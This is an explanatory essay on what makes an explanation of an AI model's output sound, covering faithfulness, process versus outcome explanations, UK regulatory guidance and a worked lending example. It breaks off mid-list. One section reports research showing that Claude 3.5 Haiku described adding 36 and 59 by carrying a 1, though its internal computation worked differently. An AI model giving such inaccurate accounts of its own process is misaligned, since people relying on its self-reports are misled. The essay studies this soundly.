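# What makes an explanation of an AI model's output sound

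## What is being asked for when someone asks for an explanation of a model's output?

An explanation of an AI model's output is an account, meant for a person, of why the model produced that output. The output might be a refused loan, a diagnosis or a chatbot's answer. Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of computer science that builds methods for producing such accounts. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) found 312 papers introducing an explanation method at twelve major conferences between 2014 and 2020. One in three of those papers supported its method with only anecdotal evidence, typically a few examples that looked right.

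People who ask for an explanation of a model's output want different things. Lawyers, regulators, engineers and philosophers all call for explainable AI, as Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter observed in *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2019), but few of them find out what the others mean by it. Here, an explanation is sound if a careful judge should accept it as an answer to the question asked. People disagree about what that requires, and often about what the question was in the first place.

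### Why the model's numbers are not enough

A learned model ("model" for short) is a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written out by a programmer. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, describes supervised learning, one important kind of training. The makers collect examples that each pair an input with the right output, such as a photograph of an animal with the animal's name. The model computes an output from an input using adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a training procedure changes these numbers to shrink the gap between the model's outputs and the right ones. The makers keep some examples out of training to use as a test, and the training has worked if the model also gets the animals right in those photographs.

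This procedure does not require the parameters to mean anything to a reader. Anyone who has the model can print them out, but Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, give two reasons why the printout would not help. First, nobody can hold that many numbers in mind and follow what they do together. Second, a parameter in a neural network (a model built from layers of simple connected units) stands for nothing in advance, even if the network is small. It has whatever value made the outputs come out right, whereas in a physicist's equation for a pendulum, one letter stands for the length of the string.

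A made-up lending model, small enough to describe in full, will serve as an example. It takes in three yes-or-no facts about an applicant: a missed payment (M), a low income (L) and a short address history (A). It produces a refusal score, and the lender refuses applicants who score 0.5 or more.

| Facts that hold | Refusal score | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0.1 | loan granted |
| M | 0.6 | refusal |
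| L | 0.4 | loan granted |
| A | 0.1 | loan granted |
| M and L | 0.7 | refusal |
| M and A | 0.6 | refusal |
| L and A | 0.8 | refusal |
| M, L and A | 0.9 | refusal |

The applicant has all three against them, gets a score of 0.9, and asks why.

For this model, the table is a complete record of which inputs lead to which outputs. Such a table is impractical for real models, because with thirty yes-or-no facts it would have more than a billion rows. Even a table of eight rows doesn't answer this applicant's question until someone picks out what is relevant to it. The table also doesn't show how the model computes its outputs, so two models that work quite differently inside could have identical tables.

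### The question and its target

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, say that to explain something is to answer the question "why?" rather than only the question "what?". They divide an explanation into the *explanandum* (here called the "target"), which describes the thing to be explained, and the *explanans*, the statements that account for it. Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, add the explanatory link, the relation that has to hold between the two. Suppose the target is the refusal of a loan and the lender offers the explanation "your income is low". The link might be that the low income made a difference to the score. Without such a link, a statement can be true and still explain nothing about the refusal, such as the statement that the lender's engineers finished the model on a Tuesday.

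A request to explain a model's output can be a request for several different things. Räz borrows an example about Adam and the apple. A fair answer to why *Adam* ate it is that nobody else was there, while the answer to why he ate the *apple* may be that there was pie but he is watching his diet. Someone refused a loan by a model can also raise different questions about that one result. "Why did I get this result?" is the broadest, and in principle covers the whole history behind the score. "Why a refusal rather than a loan?" is about what separates refused applications from granted ones. "Which application close to mine would have succeeded?" is narrower still. It is not phrased as a why-question, but Räz accepts it as a request for an explanation because the answer carries information about what the result depends on.

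Mittelstadt and colleagues, drawing on Miller's review of psychological research, report that people who ask for an explanation want to know why one thing happened *instead of* another, usually something they had expected. Räz thinks this goes too far as a claim about every explanation. If a model is simple enough, such as a weighted sum of a few quantities, the question "Why did the model produce this output?" can be answered without comparing the output to an alternative. For a large model, the answer to that question would be too long for anyone to finish reading.

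What an explanation is about is also distinct from the information it uses. Räz argues that an applicant may not want a model's inner workings explained but may still need an explanation that draws on them. Räz objects to the claim, sometimes made, that applicants have no interest in those workings, because it conflates the two.

Sometimes the reason for an output lies outside the model. *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Buchholz, 2022) describes a case in which Anne believes she was refused a loan because she earns too little, when in fact two digits of her salary were swapped on her application. A fully accurate account of how the model treats salaries might only have reinforced her mistaken belief.

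### What links an answer to its target

Philosophers of science have argued for decades about what turns true statements into an explanation. For Hempel and Oppenheim, a set of statements explains something when general laws and particular conditions together entail it. For example, when a mercury thermometer is dipped in hot water, the mercury first drops and then rises. The laws of heat expansion, plus the fact that the glass warms first, entail both movements. Hempel and Oppenheim also require the premises of a "sound" explanation to be true and not merely well supported, so an account that later evidence overturns was never a correct explanation.

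The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* sets out the standard objection with the example of a flagpole. One can deduce the length of the pole's shadow from the pole's height and the angle of the sun, and this seems to explain the shadow. One can also use the same laws to deduce the height from the shadow, but this does not explain why the pole is that tall.

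A learned model's parameters and input entail its output, so running the model is a way of deducing that output. Some philosophers have proposed to count this deduction as an explanation in Hempel's sense, but Schuster and Boge doubt that a network amounts to a law, and they add that the proposal has no connection to what XAI researchers do. A plainer objection is that the lender could run the application through the model a hundred times, derive 0.9 each time, and leave the applicant as puzzled as before. The philosopher Wesley Salmon wrote that irrelevancies are "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations", and this derivation uses all three facts whether or not each of them mattered.

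Salmon himself later held that we explain an event by tracing the causal processes and interactions that led to it, such as the paths of two billiard balls up to their collision. This account also has trouble with relevance. A ball carries both chalk and momentum along the same path, so tracing the path does not show which of them made the other ball move. Similarly, tracing every multiplication inside a neural network would not show which parts of the computation were relevant to the output.

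James Woodward's remedy is to tie explanation to intervention. On his view, a factor explains an outcome if changing that factor alone would change the outcome, so a good explanation lets someone work out what would have happened had things been different. A review of Woodward's *Making Things Happen* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls the view a powerful alternative to its rivals. According to Freiesleben and König, causal accounts, in which the explanation cites something that made a difference, dominate attempts to make the explanatory link precise. These accounts are appealing for AI models because anyone with access to a model can change an input and run it again, which is not possible with a system such as an economy.

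Philip Kitcher argued that science explains phenomena by unifying them, that is, by deriving many of them from the same few patterns of argument. By that standard, an explanation of why a model refused one applicant is better if the same few rules also explain its refusals of other applicants.

Bas van Fraassen holds that an explanation is an answer to a question, and that how good it is depends on who is asking and what they have in mind. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), he calls "explains" "radically context-dependent". Someone who asks why a conductor is warped may be comparing it with a straight one next to it or with its own shape yesterday, and may want to know a cause or a function. Kitcher and Salmon objected that if context can make any relation count as relevant, then the position of the stars can explain the hour of a person's death. Van Fraassen's natural reply is that accepted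 science rules such relations out.

Schuster and Boge conclude from this variety that several kinds of explanation may be acceptable for the same phenomenon, depending on the purpose. That seems right, though the stars example shows a limit. An engineer, a regulator and the applicant can ask the same question and want different answers, but nobody's interests can make it true that this model refuses people for a short address history alone.

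### The forms an explanation can take

*Feature attribution* gives each part of the input a number for its influence on the output. For the loan model, it would give one number each to M, L and A. It was the most common type in the survey by Nauta and colleagues. LIME, a well-known method, fits a simple model, such as a weighted sum, to the complicated model's behaviour near a single case. Mittelstadt and colleagues compare such approximations to Newtonian physics, which works well for everyday engineering but breaks down elsewhere. People who do not know how far from the original case the approximation holds can easily draw false conclusions from the numbers.

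The numbers also depend on a comparison. To measure how much a salary mattered, one has to replace it with another salary, and it is unclear which one to use. A list with one number per feature also can't show how features work together. Mittelstadt and colleagues illustrate such interactions with an example from Miller. A creature with six legs and four wings is a bee. If it has three wings, it is probably an injured bee, and if it has two, it may be a fly. To be classed as a spider, it needs both eight legs and no wings, so it is unclear how much of the judgement to attribute to the legs and how much to the wings.

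A *rationale* is a part of the input presented as the basis for the output, such as some words of a review, a patch of a photograph, or one or two of the applicant's three facts. Nauta and colleagues classify this as a yes-or-no form of attribution.

A *counterfactual* is a changed version of the input, used to find out what the model would have done instead. In the usual example, a person with an income of £30,000 learns that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. One common method searches for the input closest to the original, by some chosen measure of distance, that produces the desired output. For the loan applicant, the candidates are the table rows with scores below 0.5.

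The choice among counterfactuals depends on what the person wants to do. Freiesleben and König give the example of age. Advice on how to get the loan next time should not mention it, since nobody can become younger, but if someone suspects discrimination, age may be what they need to examine.

These three forms need only inputs and outputs. An explanation by *internal mechanism* also needs the model's activations, so it could not come from the loan table. Activations are the numbers in a neural network at one stage of its computation on an input. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what each part of a network does. They can test a proposal by intervention, changing an activation and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

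Lastly, a language model can produce a *self-explanation*, its own written account of why it gave an output. This is the easiest form of explanation to obtain and read. But it is also an output of the same model, and its fluency is not evidence that it describes the computation that produced the original output.

### Two demands in one definition

All these forms fit the definition that Nauta and colleagues adopt, in which an explanation presents, "in human-understandable terms", some or all of "the reasoning, functioning and/or behavior of a machine learning model". Reasoning here means how the model came to a particular decision, functioning means its internal workings and data structures, and behaviour means how it operates overall, as one might learn from inputs and outputs alone. An argument that the refusal was the right decision, regardless of what the model computed, falls outside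 the definition.

The definition has two requirements. An explanation must be *faithful*, meaning that it presents the model's own reasoning, functioning or behaviour rather than something invented. It must also be *comprehensible*, so that the people it is for can follow and use it. A full printout of the parameters is faithful but not comprehensible. Schuster and Boge describe a trade-off between the two, because the most faithful explanation would be a complete description of the model, and each step towards making it comprehensible leaves out detail.

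Neither demand is the same as asking for a *plausible* explanation, meaning one that convinces a human reader. Nauta and colleagues rightly warn against confusing faithfulness with plausibility. A model trained on flawed data learns nonsensical connections, and a faithful explanation of its output will include them. A reader may then reject the explanation as wrong when the fault is in the model.

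The definition allows an explanation to present only some aspects of the model, which is all any explanation of a large model can do. A partial explanation can be true and still mislead. If the lender mentions only the low income, the applicant may not realize that the missed payment also counted.

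## Does the explanation concern the result or the process that produced it?

When the loan applicant asks "why?", the lender can describe how the model arrived at the refusal or argue that refusing was the right decision. A *process explanation* describes how a model arrived at its output. An *outcome explanation*, or justification, gives reasons why the output is correct, whatever computation produced it. Regulators and computer scientists also use "process" and "outcome" for other distinctions, so two people can both want an "outcome explanation" but expect quite different things.

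### How the model computed the refusal, and whether the refusal was right

The table of scores is enough for a limited process explanation, about the model's behaviour rather than its inner workings. The missed payment alone scored 0.6, which was enough for a refusal. The low income and short address history together scored 0.8, which was also enough. All three facts applied to the applicant, so removing any one of them would still have left a refusal.

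An outcome explanation has to show that the lender was right to refuse, which usually means that the applicant would probably not have repaid. If the lender's records show that most past borrowers for whom the same three facts were true defaulted, that is equally good evidence for the refusal whether a model, a clerk or a coin toss produced it.

Either explanation can be true while the other is false. Suppose the missed payment belonged to another customer with a similar name, and this applicant would have repaid. The refusal was a mistake, but the process explanation is still true, because the model did compute its score from a recorded missed payment. Now suppose instead that the applicant is about to lose their job. The refusal may then be right, and the coming job loss is a good reason for it, but the model didn't use that reason because its inputs include nothing about jobs.

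People can also justify their own choices without describing what caused them. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who explains their choice of seat by its comfort or the lighting, when they actually chose it because of which hand they favour. The comfort may still be a good reason to sit there. A justification can also be wrong when the output is correct. Afroogh and colleagues cite a study of news verification in which a quarter of the explanations written by the language model GPT-4 gave incorrect reasons for correct labels.

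Whether a lender that can show a refusal to be right owes the applicant a process explanation as well is a matter of dispute.

### How the lender governed the model, and what happened in one decision

"Process" and "outcome" have a different meaning in official UK guidance. *Explaining decisions made with AI* is for organisations that use AI to make decisions about people. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator until September 2026, produced it with The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI.

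The ICO guidance *What goes into an explanation?* separates process-based from outcome-based explanations. A process-based explanation shows that the organisation governed its AI system well while designing and using it. An outcome-based explanation explains the result of a particular decision in everyday language. The ICO applies this distinction to six types of explanation: the reasons for a decision, who is responsible, the data, fairness, safety and performance, and the impact on people. For data, a process-based explanation covers how the organisation collected and checked its training data, while an outcome-based explanation covers which data about the person affected went into the decision.

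The ICO's terms don't match the distinction between explaining how a model computed an output and explaining why the output is correct. An account of how the model's variables and rules turn inputs into outputs is a process explanation in the sense used here, but the ICO classifies it as outcome-based. The corresponding process-based explanation, in the ICO's terms, describes the procedures the lender set up so that it could explain its decisions.

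A lender giving what the ICO calls a process-based explanation might tell the applicant, "We tested the model for bias before using it, and this team is accountable for it." An outcome-based explanation would be that the missed payment alone was enough for a refusal, as were the other two facts together. A lender could follow every procedure and still give a false account of a particular refusal, or skip the bias tests and describe the refusal accurately.

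The ICO says the primary aim of explaining a decision is "justifying a particular result to the individual" affected. It divides this aim into demonstrating responsible conduct and making the reasoning behind the result clear. Doing both does not show that the result was correct, since a responsible lender can clearly explain how its model produced a loan refusal that was wrong.

The guidance dates from May 2020, according to Leslie and Briggs's *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2021), a workbook based on it and with the same title. It is not binding, and the ICO's *Part 1 The basics of explaining AI* presents it as good practice, not as a statutory code. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the main data protection law, with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA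 world* that the old article prohibited wholly automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, apart from narrow exceptions, while the new ones are more permissive and rely on safeguards. These include giving people information about the decision and letting them contest it, according to the ICO's draft guidance *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

The ICO put the 2020 guidance under review because of the Act. It also plans a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, but the code had not yet been published when the regulator released *AdTech 3.0* (2026) on 13 November. By then the Information Commission had replaced the ICO, with the same role and powers, as the government department DCMS announced in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).

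### Explaining the whole model or a single output

Computer scientists often use "outcome explanation" in yet another sense. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) restate a distinction by Guidotti and colleagues between "model explanation" and "outcome explanation". Both involve starting with a black box, a model whose workings are hidden or too complicated to follow, and looking for a simpler predictor that a person can read.

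Model explanation uses a global predictor, *c_g* = *f*(*b*, *X*). A procedure *f* takes the black box *b* and a set of inputs *X* and produces, for example, a decision tree that approximates the black box across the set. Outcome explanation uses a local predictor, *c_l* = *f*(*b*, *x*), which the procedure derives from the black box and a single input *x*. LIME is a method for outcome explanation. Both kinds of explanation concern what the black box does, not whether its output is correct.

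For the lending model, a global predictor might be the rule "refuse everyone who has missed a payment, and nobody else". The rule agrees with the model on seven of the eight rows of the table. It fails only for people with a low income and a short address history but no missed payment.

A statement can be true of the whole model but misleading about one case, or the other way round. The model refuses everyone who has missed a payment, but it would be false to tell this applicant that the missed payment was the only reason they were refused, because without it they would have scored 0.8 and still been refused. No single change would have got this applicant the loan, but someone whose only problem was a missed payment would have got the loan without it.

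### The act of explaining and the statement it yields

"Explanation" can also mean either the act of explaining or what that act produces. *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026) describes explanation as both a process, in which someone constructs and selects relevant information, and a product, which addresses a question. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo had already drawn this distinction, and Miller took it up in the review of psychological research that many XAI researchers rely on.

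The product might be a letter giving the applicant the reasons for the refusal. The process is picking out what matters to this person, telling them, and finding out whether they have understood. Truth and falsity apply only to what the letter states, and the process is judged by whether it succeeds. A lender can send a letter that is accurate in every detail but so full of statistical jargon that the applicant learns nothing. An adviser can also patiently make a false account perfectly clear.

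Zhong adds that people interpret an explanation using their own background knowledge, so two people can understand the same display differently. Suppose the letter has the line "short address history: 0.2". An engineer may take this to mean that the score would have been 0.7 instead of 0.9 without that fact. The applicant may take it to mean that people who move house are bad at repaying loans.

### Explaining the model or the world

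The engineer reads the line as a statement about the model, and the applicant reads it as one about the world. Only the engineer's reading is justified. Afroogh and colleagues write that XAI by default "explains the model, not the world". They combine this distinction with the one between causes and correlations into a table of four cases. The examples below apply the table to the lending model, on the assumption that renters have short address histories more often than homeowners do and that the model receives no information about renting.

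| | About the model | About the world |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Causes** | Correctly identifies a cause within the model: "The short address history raised your score." | Identifies a cause within the model, but wrongly implies that it is a cause in the world: "The short address history raised your score, so moving house makes people default." |
| **Correlations** | Wrongly presents a correlation as a cause within the model: "The model refuses renters more often, so it counts renting against them." | Presents a correlation in the model as an explanation of the world: "The model refuses renters more often, so renting makes people default." |

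The top left cell describes a success, and the other three describe ways an explanation can go wrong. No cell covers a true explanation of the world, such as an economist's account of why people default.

These mistakes occur in practice. Afroogh and colleagues mention an explanation that suggested a criminal justice model depended on race, when it probably depended on age, which was correlated with race in the data. They also describe how a lending model could use age to correct for other inputs that vary with it, even if age had no relation to default. It would then be true to tell an applicant that their age affected their score, but false to say that people of their age are more likely to default.

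Afroogh and colleagues don't always keep to their own distinction. They describe a study in which the language model BERT assigned protocols in neuroradiology, and a feature attribution method highlighted the words that had influenced it. The model performed much worse when those words were removed, so they did affect its output. But experts found that the highlighting often missed the clinically decisive concepts and picked out generic or spurious terms. Afroogh and colleagues conclude that the highlighting frequently misrepresented the model's reasoning. That doesn't follow from the experts' findings, because the model may have relied on poor clinical evidence.

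An outcome explanation is also partly about the world, but it doesn't have to give causes. A missed payment can be good evidence that someone will not repay, and so help justify refusing them a loan, without causing the default. Losing a job might have caused both the missed payment and the default.

### How a language model added 36 and 59

It can be hard to find out whether a model's output about a loan was correct, but the answer to an addition problem is easy to check. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight language model that Anthropic released in October 2024, adds two-digit numbers.

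The researchers first built a "replacement model", which approximately reproduces the original model's activations using 30 million features, units that are easier to interpret than the original's. A feature often corresponds to something a person can name, such as a number that ends in 9. They then graphed which features were active for a given input and how those features influenced one another and the output. To find out what the addition features respond to, the researchers recorded the features' activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

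For the input "calc: 36+59=", the graph contained two parallel pathways. In the one that estimated the size of the answer, a feature for adding something near 57 fed into a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which fed into a feature for a sum near 92.

The other pathway found the last digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 9 fed into a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which fed into a feature for a sum ending in 5. Lindsey and colleagues compare the middle step to looking up 6 + 9 in a memorised addition table.

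Neither pathway is enough alone. "Near 92" leaves several candidates, and "ends in 5" fits 85, 95 and 105. Together they give the model's answer, 95, which is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

The researchers then asked the model in ordinary language for the sum of 36 and 59, and when it answered 95, they asked how it had got that. The model replied that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1, and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). The researchers drew a graph for this conversation too and found the same features as before, so the model had not switched to the school method when the question came in words.

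The reply is sound as an outcome explanation, because every step is correct and together the steps prove that 36 + 59 = 95. If the graph is right, the reply is false as a process explanation, although it is right that the final 5 comes from 6 + 9. The school method gets the 9 in the tens place by adding 3, 5 and the carried 1, whereas in the graph the 9 comes from the rough estimate and there is no carried 1.

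Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to two separate kinds of learning. The model learned to give explanations by simulating those in its training data, but it learned to add through changes to its parameters during training, which produced a method that its training texts need not describe.

The graph is indirect evidence, because the replacement model is an imperfect copy of the original. Lindsey and colleagues treat their graphs as hypotheses to test. They report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the inputs they tried, and the cases they published come from those successes.

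The researchers did test the 6 + 9 feature by intervention, in a setting that doesn't look like arithmetic. The feature is also active when the model completes a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 + 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit. This result supports the last-digit half of the account of 36 + 59 more directly than it supports the rough-estimate half.

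"I carried the 1" could be a true explanation of the process in a different model. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) examines networks that do compute a carry for each digit and pass it along. In 555555555 + 444444448, for example, the 1 carried from the last column changes every digit to its left. When the researchers switched only the carry that determined a particular answer digit inside a network, only that digit changed.

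### The question an explanation claims to answer

This one sum shows that the same words can be a sound answer to one question and an unsound answer to another, though it cannot settle how reliable models' accounts of themselves are in general. "How did you get that?" is a question about a process, and the model worded its reply as a report of what it had done, but the reply fails as a report. If a pupil had asked the model how to check that the answer is 95, the same arithmetic would have been a good explanation.

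The first criterion of soundness is that an explanation must answer the question it claims to answer. If a loan applicant asks how the model reached its decision and the lender replies with default rates for similar borrowers, the reply may be accurate and may even justify the refusal, but it doesn't tell the applicant what the model did. An applicant who only asks "why?" could be asking about the model's computation, the lender's conduct or their own chances of repaying. A lender that cannot ask which one they mean should at least make clear which one its answer is about.

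## How can one tell whether an explanation is true of the model?

Suppose the applicant asks what the model did, and the lender replies, "The model refused you because of your missed payment." This answers the question, but it might not be faithful, that is, true of the model. Anyone can check such a statement against the lending model's eight-row table. Nobody has a table like that for a large neural network, so researchers have devised tests of faithfulness, but these can disagree even about a model as small as the lender's.

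### Faithful and plausible

Researchers often draw on Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) to distinguish a faithful explanation, which reflects how the model reasoned, from a merely plausible one. Neither term was new, but Jacovi and Goldberg found that many papers conflated the two and that most never specified which one they were testing. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. A convincing but false explanation may be the worst outcome here, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

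Asking people whether an explanation looks right measures only how plausible it is. People can't tell whether it matches the model, because if they understood the model that well, they wouldn't need the explanation. Comparing the explanation with the evidence experts consider relevant has a similar flaw, since the model may have relied on bad evidence.

An explanation can help people make better decisions without being true of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing, so they would trust the model more when it is right and do better at their task. Yet the highlighting would be unrelated to how the model reached its answers.

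Jacovi and Goldberg are equally wary of models whose makers call them interpretable by design. Many language models compute "attention" weights, which set how much each part of the text contributes at a given step. Some researchers treated these weights as a ready-made explanation, but later work cast doubt on whether that explanation was faithful.

### The truth and the whole truth

An explanation can fall short by including something false or by leaving something out. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) distinguish these failings with two terms borrowed from logic in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right*. *Soundness* is the extent to which each part of an explanation is true of the system ("nothing but the truth"), and *completeness* is the extent to which the explanation covers the system ("the whole truth"). Their "soundness" is narrower than the general sense of a sound explanation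 as one that a careful judge should accept.

The statement "a missed payment alone is enough for a refusal" is fully sound in Kulesza's sense, but it leaves out most of the lending model. The rule "the model refuses everyone who has missed a payment, and nobody else" covers every applicant but is wrong about one row of the table.

Kulesza and colleagues varied soundness and completeness separately in a study with 17 people and a music recommender that chose songs using 100 decision trees. The most sound explanations described those trees, while the least sound described a single rule about one feature of the song. The less complete explanations showed fewer of the listeners with similar tastes and left out the overview of how the system worked. The researchers scored participants on the correct and incorrect things they said about the recommender. People whose explanations were high in both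 soundness and completeness earned three of the top four scores. Kulesza and colleagues concluded that completeness mattered more for understanding, but that people lost trust in very unsound explanations and found them more taxing. With only about four people in each group, the evidence for these conclusions is only suggestive.

Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation of a complicated model can be strictly faithful. An explanation is simpler than the model, so it loses information, and for some inputs it will not match the model's behavior. Researchers can therefore nearly always find a counterexample to an explanation method, but Jacovi and Goldberg consider it unproductive to keep looking for them. They call strict faithfulness a "unicorn" and want researchers to measure how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and inputs. Their argument applies most strongly to explanations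 used as substitutes for the model across many inputs. A more limited statement, such as the one about the missed payment alone, can be strictly true.

### Matching the outputs or matching the steps

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls an explanation *behaviourally faithful* if it yields the same outputs as the model, and *explanatorily faithful* if its steps match the model's internal steps. To be explanatorily faithful on a particular set of inputs, an explanation has to predict the activations at each layer *i* of the network. The closer its predictions, *s_i*, are to the model's real activations, *x_i*, the more faithful it is.

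Two programs could both produce the lender's table. One stores the eight rows and looks up the applicant's. The other calculates the score from a formula in which each letter is 1 if the fact holds and 0 if it doesn't:

score = 0.1 + 0.5*M* + 0.3*L* − 0.2*ML* + 0.4*LA* − 0.2*MLA*

Both programs give this applicant 0.9. The statement "the model added 0.4 because you have both a low income and a short address history" describes a real step in the calculating program. The look-up program has no such step, although the formula predicts its outputs perfectly.

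No test that uses only inputs and outputs can tell these programs apart. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The two lending programs are a counterexample. Claude 3.5 Haiku and a schoolchild are another, since both can add 36 and 59 correctly by different methods.

Researchers who look inside a network sometimes still judge their explanations by its outputs. A *circuit* is a part of a network that researchers propose is responsible for some task. According to *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), a circuit is faithful if disabling every connection outside it doesn't change how well the model does the task. The paper compares two automatic methods for finding circuits. Both methods' circuits overlapped heavily with ones researchers had already identified through interventions,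 but one method's circuits were less faithful. Overlap with an accepted circuit is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is faithful, as is agreement between explanation methods in general. Even when a circuit is faithful, researchers may be wrong about what its parts do.

How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. The applicant wants to know which facts made a difference, so it doesn't matter to them if the lender confuses the look-up program with the calculating one. But an engineer who plans to remove the 0.4 penalty needs to know whether the program contains one.

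### Three measures and a conflict

Most measures of faithfulness concern outputs. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two for rationales. Let *x* be the full input, *R* the rationale, and *s* the model's score for the output it gave:

sufficiency = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*R* alone)

comprehensiveness = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* without *R*)

Despite its name, sufficiency is better when it is low, because the rationale alone then produces nearly the original score. High comprehensiveness is better because it means that the score falls sharply when the rationale is removed.

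For feature attributions, Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, defined *infidelity*. Here *φ* is the list of numbers that the attribution gives to the features, and *I* is a change to the input, which turns *x* into *x* − *I*:

infidelity = the average, over many changes *I*, of (*I* · *φ* − [*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* − *I*)])²

The term *I* · *φ* is the drop in score that the attribution predicts. It is the sum of the changes in each feature, each multiplied by that feature's number. The part in square brackets is the actual drop. An infidelity of zero means every prediction was exactly right.

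The lender's table has enough information to calculate the sufficiency and comprehensiveness of every rationale of one or two facts. Removing a fact here means changing it from yes to no.

| Rationale | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| M (missed payment) | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 |
| L (low income) | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 |
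| A (short address history) | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 |
| M and L | 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 |
| M and A | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 |
| L and A | 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 |

"Missed payment" is a better rationale than "low income" by sufficiency, but a worse one by comprehensiveness. Allowing two facts in the rationale doesn't resolve this conflict, because the best pair is low income and short address history by sufficiency, but missed payment and low income by comprehensiveness.

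The same conflict occurs in real models. DeYoung and colleagues tested three ways of identifying important words on seven collections of texts: attention weights, gradients (how much the score responds to a tiny change in each word's numerical representation) and LIME. For five of the seven collections, gradients scored better than attention on comprehensiveness but worse on sufficiency. However, LIME scored better than both other methods on both measures for six of the seven.

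DeYoung and colleagues also compared the words each method chose with the words people had marked as evidence. On film reviews, attention agreed best with people, scoring 0.42 out of 1 against LIME's 0.28, but LIME was more comprehensive, scoring 0.19 against attention's 0.13. A researcher who judged the two methods by how sensible their choices looked would have preferred attention, the less faithful method.

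Text poses a further problem. Every row of the lender's table describes a possible applicant, but a review with a fifth of its words missing may be unlike anything the model saw in training. The review's score might fall because the text is garbled, not because the missing words mattered.

### Sharing out the score

Giving each fact a number might break the tie between "missed payment" and "low income". The best-known way to do this is the *Shapley value*, from game theory, which divides the difference between the applicant's score and a reference score among the facts. Here the reference is an applicant with none of the three facts, who scores 0.1. Starting from that applicant, one adds each fact in turn and notes how much it raises the score. The amounts depend on the order, so one averages them for each fact over every possible order.

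| Order of adding | Rise from M | Rise from L | Rise from A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M, L, A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| M, A, L | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| L, M, A | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| L, A, M | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| A, M, L | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| A, L, M | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Average | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.13 |

The averages add up to 0.8, the difference between 0.9 and 0.1. But M and L get one third each, so they are still tied.

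Infidelity does break the tie, but the result depends on which changes one makes to the input. Suppose one removes a single fact at a time, each equally often. The score drops by 0.1 without M, 0.3 without L and 0.2 without A. An attribution with those three numbers has an infidelity of zero, the best possible, and it ranks the missed payment last. The Shapley values have an infidelity of 0.02.

Yeh and colleagues prove that other attributions do best under other changes. If one removes features in groups of every size, and weights each size in a particular way, the Shapley values have the lowest infidelity. If one makes smaller and smaller changes to one feature at a time, the best attribution approaches the gradient. The choice of changes therefore largely determines which attribution scores best.

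Some researchers test whether an explanation stays much the same when the input changes slightly. This test can expose an erratic method, but stability is a poor goal in itself because, as Yeh and colleagues point out, the most stable explanation is one that never changes. For example, a lender that told everyone "you did not meet our criteria" would get a perfect score for stability.

### What the word "faithful" leaves open

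Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that conflicts between measures of faithfulness don't show that any of the measures is wrong. A faithful explanation is accurate about the model, but only a definite claim can be accurate, and a rationale or a list of numbers is not one. For example, "missed payment", given as the reason for a refusal, could mean that the missed payment was enough for a refusal or that the refusal depended on it.

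Once the lender has put the claim in a full sentence, one can tell from the table whether it is true. The missed payment was enough for a refusal, but the refusal did not depend on it. The low income was not enough for a refusal, and the refusal did not depend on it either.

According to Shanklin and colleagues, each measure settles three matters that the word "faithful" leaves open:

- **Comparisons.** To calculate sufficiency, one compares the input with a version that contains only the rationale. For comprehensiveness, the other version contains everything else. For infidelity, there can be many altered versions.
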